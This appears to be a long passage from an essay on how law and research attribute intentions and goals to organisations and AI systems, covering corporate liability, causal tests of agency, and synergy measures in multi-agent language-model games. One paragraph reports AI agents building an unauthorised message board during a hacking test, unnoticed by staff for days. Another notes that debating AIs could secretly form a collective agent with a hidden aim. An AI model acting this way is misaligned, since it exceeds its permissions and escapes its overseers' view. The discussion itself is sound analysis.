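A cancer screening programme that runs exactly as designed will certainly and regularly give some healthy people false alarms, but nobody would call false alarms its purpose. Bant's model is more careful than the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, because it separates intended conduct from intended results. But her main evidence of specific intention is still regular results, which are misleading in the screening example.

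Her discussion of predatory schemes suggests that a better test is whether the system would still achieve its purpose without the harm. Screening would work better without false alarms, but National Exchange would have made no money if every shareholder had known what their shares were worth. Robodebt is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much the scheme would have collected from genuine debts alone.

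In Hillside, the company's rules kept couriers away month after month, and the software and the bonus worked as designed, so a plea of mistake would fail. A court that followed Bant could find a specific intention to withdraw. That finding would be harsh for the period before anyone noticed, but more reasonable after the manager paid for extra couriers, saw the service lapse again and left the rules alone, because Bant gives great weight to how a company responds to the harm it causes.

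Anyone can see what dividing by 26 will do, but a company may not be able to tell from a trained model's millions of numbers why the model rejects certain applicants. Bant would look at the choices around the software, such as its default settings and the limits within which it operates. A court could also consider what the company trained the model to achieve and whether anyone monitored the results. This evidence can show that a company was reckless in using a model it did not understand, but not that it knew of a particular bias before the results revealed it.

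The test for mistake is also harder to apply to trained models. A court can compare pancakes with a cake recipe, but a model may have no written recipe for what it should do in each case. The agents that built an unauthorised message board during OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 are an even harder case. The practice was organised and repeated, but OpenAI's staff did not find out about the attack for several days, so it is doubtful that the company had adopted the practice. Bant's view that code has no autonomy makes it natural to treat such agents as the company's tools, but it doesn't explain which of their practices belong to the company.

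### Whose system is it?

The same problem arises for corporate groups. Since the English case of *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897, the law has treated a company as a person separate from its shareholders. A parent company is therefore not generally liable for what its subsidiaries do, unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and disregards the separation. Courts rarely do this, and their grounds for doing so are obscure.

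Bant argues that courts can often hold a parent company liable without piercing the corporate veil. For example, a parent might write a misleading sales script, set commissions that reward its use, and have three subsidiaries sell insurance with it. The subsidiaries remain separate companies, but together they carry out one system, which may manifest the parent's knowledge and intention. The parent would then be liable for its own wrong. Similarly, in her recipe example, it makes no difference whether the cook's helper works for an outside care agency. A court would still need a legal rule that makes the parent responsible for the conduct, because Bant's model covers only the state of mind.

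The court must also decide when a system is the parent company's own. Edelman described systems built with the authority of senior people in the company. Bant thinks that requiring formal approval would bring back the directing mind test, because executives could again say they had never heard of the practice. She would also accept tacit adoption, which a company might show, for instance, by training staff in a practice and paying bonuses for it. Her rule is harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for a company to know in advance which of its employees' or subsidiaries' habits a court will treat as its own.

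### The argument in English law

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed corporate criminal liability in 2021 and 2022. One of its examples was Action 4 Employment, a company that ran a government training scheme. Ten employees pleaded guilty to or were convicted of offences involving false documents, and their 167 false claims cost the government £289,000. The judge called the fraud "systemic", while the chief executive said the company had a zero-tolerance policy. Bant would ask how managers trained staff, what targets they set, and whether anybody checked the claims. If the company had taught and rewarded the practice, its official policy would be no defence. She also thinks this approach is fairer than prosecuting middle-ranking employees in place of a company that can't be held liable.

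For some 20 years, the British Post Office accused local branch operators of theft and false accounting on the basis of a faulty computer system called Horizon. As a further argument for her model, Bant suggests it could show that the organisation itself was at fault, since the Post Office kept using the system despite growing evidence of harm.

The Law Commission questioned whether courts could reason about companies' minds as they do about people's, and whether they could derive the specific mental states that criminal offences require. Bant answers the first concern by distinguishing between inferring a mind and constructing one, and the second with worked definitions of intention, knowledge and recklessness. The Commission rejected a related Australian idea, that a company can be guilty because its "corporate culture" tolerates crime, partly because it was unclear what prosecutors would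 have to prove. According to Bant, however, the Commission concluded that Systems Intentionality was worth trying in legislation.

Parliament has chosen other remedies. Laws passed in 2010 and 2017 make companies liable for failing to prevent bribery or the facilitation of tax evasion, unless they had proper procedures in place. A 2023 act makes a company guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his authority. These rules are easier to apply because prosecutors do not have to show what the company itself intended, but they must still find a person who did wrong. Bant also objects that convicting a company of failing to prevent a crime condemns it less severely than finding that it acted deliberately.

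## Causal tests for goals at the level of the whole

Parliament could write laws that work without knowing what a company intended, but an investigator asking whether the delivery platform is trying to keep couriers out of Hillside has to answer the question of intent. The delivery records fit both answers, and only a change in conditions, such as the public lift, can tell them apart. Since 2022, AI researchers have built formal tests on this idea, mainly to detect goals that nobody meant an AI system to have. The tests turn Dennett's advice to predict a thing's behaviour from its goals into a calculation, and the most recent one covers groups.

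### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

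The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but ice sends it the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time if it tries to go right and 30 per cent if it tries to go left. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter can also make the floor so icy that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. A mouse that wants cheese should then learn to try to go away from it. The mouse needs these trials to learn because, if the cheese were moved just once without the mouse knowing, it would only go the wrong way.

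The mouse might want to reach the right-hand square for its own sake or only because the cheese is usually there. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ends from means by removing the link between them. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese equally often on either square. A mouse that wants only cheese would have no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so if it still adjusts, it values the square itself.

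The investigator would make deliveries in Hillside as quick as anywhere else and enter the new times in the software. She would then change which orders take couriers through the district, for example by closing a road around it. If the platform changes its offers to keep couriers out, it values having no couriers in Hillside. Otherwise, Hillside mattered only because deliveries there were slow.

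Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, whereas designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for software that stops learning after training. The delivery software keeps learning, and it adapts when a street becomes slower. It would not adapt if customers began to care more about the price of a meal than about how fast it arrives, because it has no data on that, but the managers would probably notice and change the software. The company would then adapt to more changes than its software does.

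Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to systems that recommend online content. Such a system can gain clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help if engineers build the model from past users' behaviour. If content affected people's opinions differently, the data would change, and so would the model and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the influence is goal-directed. This test can therefore detect a goal that no designer chose, whereas Van de Poel looked for designed values in a similar recommender and found only an unintended result.

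The full method uses the results of many such experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. It is reliable only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best possible way. It also wrongly counts a person and a robot as one agent when they have exactly the same goal.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

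MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An investigator calculates it in four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number.
2. For each level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This produces a range of predictions, from careless to perfect pursuit, without assuming anything else about how the system works.
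3. Find the prediction that best fits what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

In symbols:

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, U is the goal, and π′ is any of the predictions from step 2. π′(d | s) is the probability that a prediction gives to decision d when the system has information s, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over all the decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.

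Suppose there is no ice, and a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average accuracy, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess between the two directions scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses between the directions at random scores 0.

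The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. Doubling every number in the utility function doesn't change the score, and it is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

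MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agents act more randomly and when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. Likewise, avoiding bankruptcy for a week is weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid it, since nearly every company does. When they instead used their algorithm to find the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high even with a large target. The agents always went to the nearest part of the target, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the real one did.

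The Hillside example shows how much a goal's score depends on the conditions in which an investigator observes the system. Suppose the software offers each free courier an order from either Hillside or the centre. Orders from Hillside always take longer to deliver, and the software chooses the centre 95 per cent of the time. The goals of delivering quickly and keeping Hillside empty then have the same MEG, about 0.49 per offer. After the city builds a lift and somebody enters the new delivery times, Hillside is quicker for half of the offers. If the software now chooses the quicker order 95 per cent of the time, delivering quickly still scores 0.49, but keeping Hillside empty scores zero because the software chooses Hillside half the time.

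MacDermott and colleagues say that no one can calculate MEG from observation alone. An investigator must be able to try out different behaviours in the system's surroundings and measure the results. Investigators can do this in a simulated grid, but not with a city's restaurants and couriers.

### Replacing many agents with one

A group could pass either test and still be only several agents who happen to want the same thing. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) therefore ask when a simpler model of one agent can replace a detailed model of many agents and still make the right predictions. Like Dennett, they judge agency by whether treating the group as rational and goal-directed predicts its behavior, though they do not claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

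They start with a causal game, a diagram that shows who makes each decision, what information they have, what each decision affects, and what each agent wants. Every element also has a mechanism. For a decision, this is the decision-maker's policy, the rule for choosing an action based on the available information. For anything else, it is the law or process that produces it. A policy may depend on other mechanisms, such as when a shop's pricing policy depends on how customers respond to prices.

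An element is an agent relative to a particular goal and a standard of rationality if its policy meets that standard whatever the other mechanisms are. The main standard is best response, which requires that no other policy would serve the goal better on average, given what everyone else is doing. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, given the same information.

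The simpler model is a valid causal abstraction if it correctly predicts how the system behaves both as it stands and when something is changed. Suppose a change in tax leads a thousand citizens to vote differently, and their country then pollutes less. A model that represents the country as one agent must include a change that corresponds to the tax change and predict the same drop in pollution. If it does this for all the relevant changes, and the country is an agent in the simpler model, Jørgensen and colleagues count the citizens as a collective agent.

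They use this definition to solve a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common type of AI system that learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward, yet the combined system seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that it would also be correct to model the system as one reward-seeking agent, but had not given a general reason.

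A shop could work in the same way. Suppose the manager's bonus depends on the sales that a forecaster predicts for the window display she chooses, while the forecaster's bonus depends only on accuracy. He predicts 41 sales a day for hats and 76 for scarves, so the manager displays scarves. When the fashion changes, he predicts 69 for hats and 34 for scarves, and she switches to hats. Neither is paid for actual sales, but together they behave like one person trying to sell as much as possible. Jørgensen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a simple actor-critic system: the one-agent model gives the same action as the actor-critic system for every possible change to the rewards or to the effects of the actions.

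That proof does not cover interference with the critic, which has no counterpart in the simpler model. If a hat supplier bribes the forecaster, the manager may display hats that nobody buys, and the model that treats the shop as a single sales-seeking agent will predict wrongly. Whether the shop counts as one agent therefore depends partly on which changes an investigator considers.

On this account, collective agency requires more than a shared goal. Suppose two hospital departments each choose between an old and a new records system. The hospital gains 1 if both use the old system, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Both departments want the hospital to gain as much as possible. If both use the old system, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent making both decisions would choose the new system. Jørgensen and colleagues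 show, in an example with this structure, that the two agents do not form a single agent when each makes the best response to the other's choice, but do when each assumes that the other will adapt. This result supports List's view that a common aim does not make strikers a group agent. The account also avoids the error that Kenton and colleagues' method produces with people and robots.

### Groups whose members never change their rules

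Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a group as a whole cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member's policy would stay the same however the rest of the world worked. Such members may still react to events, as clerks do when they look up each price in a book, but nothing would make them use a different book. The conditions are that every situation in the simpler model corresponds to a change that could occur in the detailed model, and that the simpler model does not combine different pieces of information to which the members react.

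This is because, in any two situations that the simpler model describes, the members in the detailed model follow the same rules. When they have the same information, they do the same things, and so does the group. But a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two situations while having the same information, so the group is not a non-trivial agent. The condition about information keeps an observer from mistaking a response to different information for a change of policy. For example, if a trading office buys when prices fall and sells when they rise, an observer who records only that prices "moved" may think that its policy has changed when falls have become more common.

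This result supports the realist's doubts about the grain-trading office. Its enormous book lists only prices, so the clerks would go on placing the same orders even if a new tax took all the profit. Outsiders who assumed the office wanted profit would then make wrong predictions.

The proposition rules out few real organisations, because most contain people who would change their policies if the consequences changed. Having responsive members is also not enough to make a group an agent, as the hospital departments show. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proposition as only a first example of this kind of result, and they hope such results could help to check AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters secretly formed a collective agent with another aim.

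### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To show how the framework could measure the degree of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by the combined pollution of all five countries. Each country pollutes at the level reached when nobody in any country can do better by voting differently.

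In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a goal of the same form:

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A measures how much the country gains from polluting, B how quickly that gain runs out, and D how much the total harms it. If every country responds in the best way to the others, the results are:

Q = ½ Σ(A/B) ÷ (1 + Σ(D/B))

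q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

If two countries, Upland and Lowland, each have A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5, total pollution is ½ × 8 ÷ 2 = 2, and each country pollutes 1. If a campaign then persuades Uplanders to value pollution less, lowering Upland's A/B to 3, the total falls to ½ × 7 ÷ 2 = 1.75. Upland's share is 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625, and Lowland's is 2 − 0.875 = 1.125. Nobody in Lowland has changed their preferences, but the country pollutes more because Upland's restraint has made extra pollution less harmful. If Lowland had stayed at 1, Upland would have chosen about 0.67, and the total would have fallen further, to 1.67. To predict Lowland's increase with this model, one has to treat Lowland as responding to Upland.

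In the simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues changed citizens' preferences at random 1,000 times and trained a neural network to translate each set of changes into new values of A/B for the five countries. They then tested the model on 500 further changes. For comparison, they used a prediction that pollution would stay at its original level. They tried three voting rules:

- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting: citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit, and payments make honesty the best policy.
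- Median voting: the country adopts the middle vote.
- Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides for the whole country.

| Voting rule | Average error if one predicts no change | Average error if one treats countries as agents | Effect of treating countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | Error falls by 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | Error falls by 88.6% |
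| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | Error rises by 9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the citizens' benefits add up to a formula of the same form as the country's goal, so each country is an agent by construction. The 95.0 per cent improvement is therefore not a discovery about voting, and the remaining error shows only that the network learned the translation imperfectly. Median voting provides better evidence, because that rule does not guarantee that a country will behave like one agent. This result concerns whether a group responds to change as a single agent would, whereas the theorem about combining judgments concerned whether a group can remain consistent.

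The failure under the random dictator is harder to interpret. Once a dictator is chosen by lot, each country follows that person's preferences perfectly, so an observer who knew who the dictator was could predict the country's response. But the country has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next. The simulation therefore supports attributing a goal to an organisation only if the goal stays the same when the people in charge change.

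Predicting no change is also a weak baseline. A neural network that predicted pollution levels directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well under median voting. Jørgensen and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their result shows that treating countries as agents works, but not that it works better than a simpler description. They call the example a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism.

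### Different goals that fit the same behaviour

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. If a company valued all outcomes equally, everything it did would count as a best response, because nothing else would serve its goal better. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with constant utility functions, which is one reason they define non-trivial agents separately. But that definition only requires behaviour to vary, so a company that changed its policies for no good reason would still qualify as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. To say something informative, an investigator has to name a goal that would rule out some of the things the company might do.

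MEG has a similar weakness if the goal concerns the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that any completely predictable system gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they recommend defining goals by results outside the system, such as how long customers wait for their meals.

Even among sensible goals, more than one usually fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse methods that infer a goal from behaviour and conclude that several goals are typically compatible with the same policy. Experiments can narrow the choice, as the lift did in Hillside. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, experiments could in principle identify an agent's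 goal completely, but only if the agent pursued it perfectly, even in new surroundings, and the observer could see everything and design those surroundings. They think language models are unlikely to meet these requirements, and a company is no more likely to meet them.

Arghal and colleagues' own experiments show how hard it is to interpret even one simple agent. They asked a language model to find its way across small grids. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It might have valued keys, or it might have wrongly expected to need one. The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. They conclude that researchers need to look inside a system as well as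 at its behaviour, but add that there is no established method yet for reliably attributing goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic. They point out that goals can be more or less specific, so a mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. Examining a system's internals may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because they did not examine the networks' activity during a task, and Arghal and colleagues recovered useful information from a model's activity.

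They also object that a measure designed for one agent fails when agents respond to each other. If two mice want the same cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff. To predict either mouse, an observer must model what each thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Organisations consist largely of such relationships. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a partial answer, since an observer with a valid one-agent model of a department would not have to model everybody in it, though someone must first show that the simpler model is valid.

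Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects only how well a chosen model fits a system. The premise does not quite support the conclusion. Once an investigator has chosen a goal and a set of conditions, how well that goal predicts behaviour is a matter of fact, though the score does not show whether she chose the right model.

### Where the system begins and ends

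Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgment about agency depends on choices the observer has already made. By the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. The observer has to decide what counts as meeting each condition, and Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. For example, when a person uses a stick to feel her way, the observer can draw the boundary to include the stick or leave it out. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work, but it is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' statement that the results of their own method depend on which variables the investigator includes.

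An investigator's findings about an organisation depend heavily on where she draws the system's boundary. If she includes only the delivery company's software, she will find something that adapts only to travel times. If she adds the managers, she may find a system that also adapts to changes in what customers want. If she adds the couriers, she will find several people responding to a bonus, and it becomes unclear whether they and the software form one agent. Courts had the same difficulty with AMP's fees, where the intention depended on whether the system included the missing checks.

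The definition of adapting can matter just as much. The grain office's book never changes, so its policy is fixed if the policy is the whole book. But the book lists orders for every sequence of prices, so if bad harvests stop raising prices, the office may later place different orders than it otherwise would have. An observer who treats each day's page as the policy will see the policy adapt to the new market, and the proposition about fixed rules will no longer exclude the office. The same choice arises for a language model that no longer learns from training but adjusts to what it reads during a conversation.

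For most practical purposes, these choices are less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. Someone who wants to restore deliveries to Hillside has good reason to include whoever can change the bonus, because leaving them out will lead to bad predictions about the effects of reform. A city official deciding whom to fine may reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere. The two could reach different verdicts without either being mistaken, so anyone who reports that an organisation is an agent should also report the boundary, goal and changes they considered.

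### Trying the tests on real organisations

Nobody appears to have applied any of these tests to a real organisation of people and machines. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper, MacDermott and colleagues used a simulated grid, Arghal and colleagues studied one language model at a time, and the voting study used simulated citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues list groups of language-model agents as a future application. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studies such groups, but it measures synergy between the agents rather than testing whether the group has a goal.

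A direct test would be difficult. The investigator would have to change what an organisation's actions achieve, make sure the organisation learned about it, and keep everything else the same. Jørgensen and colleagues could do this 1,000 times in a few minutes on a laptop, while a real company might face only a few comparable changes in a decade. Its staff might also behave differently if they knew about the experiment.

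Instead of running an experiment, an investigator could study changes that happen anyway, such as a new tax, a new road or the loss of a major customer. Before each change, she would write down what the organisation would do if it were pursuing each of several goals, and what it would do if it were only following its rules and routines. This would be less conclusive than an experiment because other things would change at the same time, but she would be making forecasts rather than explaining the organisation's behaviour afterwards.

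## Measuring coordination without assuming goals

To make those forecasts, the investigator has to list goals the organisation might be pursuing, and she may leave out the right one. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring how much information about what happens next can be obtained from the parts of a system together but not from any one part alone. Their methods come from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication channels.

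### Mutual information and synergy

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The general measure is entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of each outcome y. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

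H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and each switch is up or down at random. The light is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match, a rule called exclusive-or.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
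| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Someone who sees only one of the switches learns nothing about whether the light is on, because it is on half the time whether that switch is up or down, but seeing both switches is enough to know. Each switch alone therefore has no mutual information with the light, while the two together have one bit. Information that parts carry only in combination is called synergy.

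Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if they find synergy of this kind. They divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundant information is available from either source, as when two clerks hold copies of the same order, while unique information is available from only one. For the staircase light, the whole bit is synergy because neither switch carries any information about the light by itself.

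In most other cases the result depends on how researchers define redundancy, because mutual information provides only three equations for the four unknowns. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the information carried by the less informative source. This rule can indicate synergy where there is none. For example, suppose two unconnected lamps are each on or off at random and stay that way. Tomorrow's state of the pair contains two bits, and each lamp's state today provides one of them. Under the rule, one bit is redundant even though the lamps are unconnected, so another bit has to be classed as synergy for the total to be two. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose.

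### Finding where an individual ends

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its future. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use without knowing in advance what its living things looked like. The visitors would divide everything they had measured into a system, S, and its environment, E, and calculate three scores for the system's next state, S′:

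- Organismal individuality, I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
- Colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Suppose many trading desks each either hold a certain share or do not, half of them hold it at the start, and its price rises or falls at random each day. Three possible rules give these scores, in bits:

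| What the desk does | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds the share after a rise and not after a fall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes its position after a fall and keeps it after a rise | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last rule is exclusive-or again, which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) gave as the standard example in an earlier version of the paper. Someone who saw the price change can work out tomorrow's position from today's, but today's position gives no information about tomorrow's to someone who missed the change.

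An investigator can look for a boundary by moving things from the environment into the system and recalculating. For the delivery platform, she might start with the routing software and add the couriers. Their refusals affect the software's next predictions, and counting that influence as internal lowers environmental determination. But couriers also respond to rain and to rival employers, which raises it. If the first effect is larger, she has some reason to include them. Trying every division soon becomes impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be split in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for twenty variables.

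Krakauer and colleagues admit that this does not yet give a precise boundary, because the two individuality scores never fall as the system grows. Counting the town hall clock as part of a company would raise the company's organismal score, since clocks are very predictable. They suggest a penalty for size but do not say how large it should be. Averaging the score over the parts would not reliably exclude the clock, because a sufficiently predictable part raises the average. A better check is whether the states of the company and the clock together predict their joint future any better than each one's state predicts its own future.

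### A guessing game for language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl used synergy to study groups of AI agents. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not know how many others were playing or what they had guessed.

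Agents that all reason alike will usually fail at this. If the target is 237 and everyone guesses 23, the total is too low, but if everyone guesses 24, it is too high. Some agents have to guess differently from the rest. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- Plain: search for the number by repeatedly halving the range.
- Persona: do the same, with a different invented biography for each agent.
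- Theory of mind: also consider what the other agents might guess, and complement them.

One of his measures asks whether two agents' current guesses jointly reveal something about the pair's next guesses. Another uses the group's error, V, meaning the difference between its total and the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent's guess now; V next)

The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added together.

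Riedl concluded that all three kinds of group showed synergy, but the evidence is mixed. On the error measure, about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed a 5 per cent significance test, which is fewer than chance would produce. The result became highly significant only when he combined all the groups. On the pair measure, 32 per cent passed, and the theory-of-mind groups had the lowest rate, at 18 per cent.

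The pair measure also has the problem of the two lamps, since its target is the joint future of two agents. Agents that respond predictably to the feedback might score positively without ever coordinating. This makes comparisons with uncoordinated groups essential, and Riedl made several. When he sorted guesses into three ranges instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that each searched alone, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. When he adjusted just for steady trends over time, only the other two kinds of group passed. The comparison with solitary searchers is more relevant, but the result needs replicating because it reverses when the baseline changes.

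The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect on stability. Three agents' guesses together helped predict the group's next error only under this prompt. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best two of those agents, so the stability seems to have come from agents following the same feedback rather than from more intricate cooperation. Groups given this prompt did not win significantly more often. Across all the groups, synergy and redundancy predicted success in combination, but neither did alone.

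Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in at most 14 per cent of its games under any prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. Qwen3 sometimes repeated the same reasoning endlessly because a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, without accounting for changes in the other agents' guesses in between.

### Human groups and mixed pairs

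*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played the same game in 18 groups of 2 to 17. In half the games, players also learned how far off their total was. When the total was 30 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 23 and groups of models by about 42. Because the models overcorrected, their totals kept swinging from one side of the target to the other.

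In the largest human groups, 19 per cent of players kept the same guess throughout a game of this kind, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language model did this, and the models hardly improved over successive games, whereas human groups became faster. But when the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", small groups of every model finished faster on average than small human groups.

Maini and colleagues did not calculate synergy, so their study does not replicate Riedl's main finding. It does suggest that people divided the work in a way the models did not. Both studies used models well behind those available in late 2026, so current agents may coordinate differently.

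For mixed groups, Riedl and Rosas reinterpret a study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so the AI's own answers cannot explain this improvement. Because people also knew little about the hardest questions to begin with, Riedl and Rosas conclude that most of the improvement was synergy. But their definition of synergy is broad enough to include cases where the AI's reply prompts someone to remember what she already knew, which a diary could also do.

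### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that concerns how a system responds to information over time. They distinguish three classes, where R is the system's output and I its input:

- Class I systems react without memory: R = αI + noise, where α does not depend on the input.
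- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, T: R = T[I] + noise.
- Class III systems also change their rule in response to their own output: next T = G(present T, R).

A thermostat that starts heating below 18 degrees and stops above 20 belongs to Class II. At 19 degrees, whether it is heating depends on what happened earlier. If it also widened the gap between the two temperatures whenever it had been switching too often, it would belong to Class III. Kagan and colleagues hold that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent.

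One way to classify a system is to feed it a regularly varying signal and plot its output against its input. A system with memory traces a loop, because it responds differently to the same input on the way up and on the way down. If the loop shifts from one cycle to the next, the rule linking input to output seems to be changing. A second check is whether the strength and delay of the response drift. In simulations of this method, only an electrical component that adjusted its own sensitivity showed such changes.

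An organisation's responses can change over time for reasons other than learning. A welfare office, for example, may become stricter because a minister has cut its budget. Even the formula for Class I allows α to vary with outside conditions. To attribute the change to learning, an investigator would therefore have to show that the office's own earlier decisions caused it.

The class also depends on what an observer counts as the system's rule, as with the grain office's book. The electrical component's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, so an observer who treats the sensitivity as part of the component's memory will put the component in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on such choices, but the classes Kagan and colleagues propose seem to depend on them too.

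Not everyone would accept the condition as necessary, either. A chess program that never learns from its games belongs to Class II, but it pursues checkmate and adjusts to its opponent's moves, which is enough for agency in the thin sense.

### Synergy without agency

The staircase light has as much synergy as two switches and a light can have, but it does not pursue anything. Neither does a parity circuit with more switches, where the light is on whenever an odd number of them are up. With ten switches, someone who can see only nine cannot tell whether the light is on. No amount of synergy could therefore be sufficient for agency. Riedl likewise warns in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

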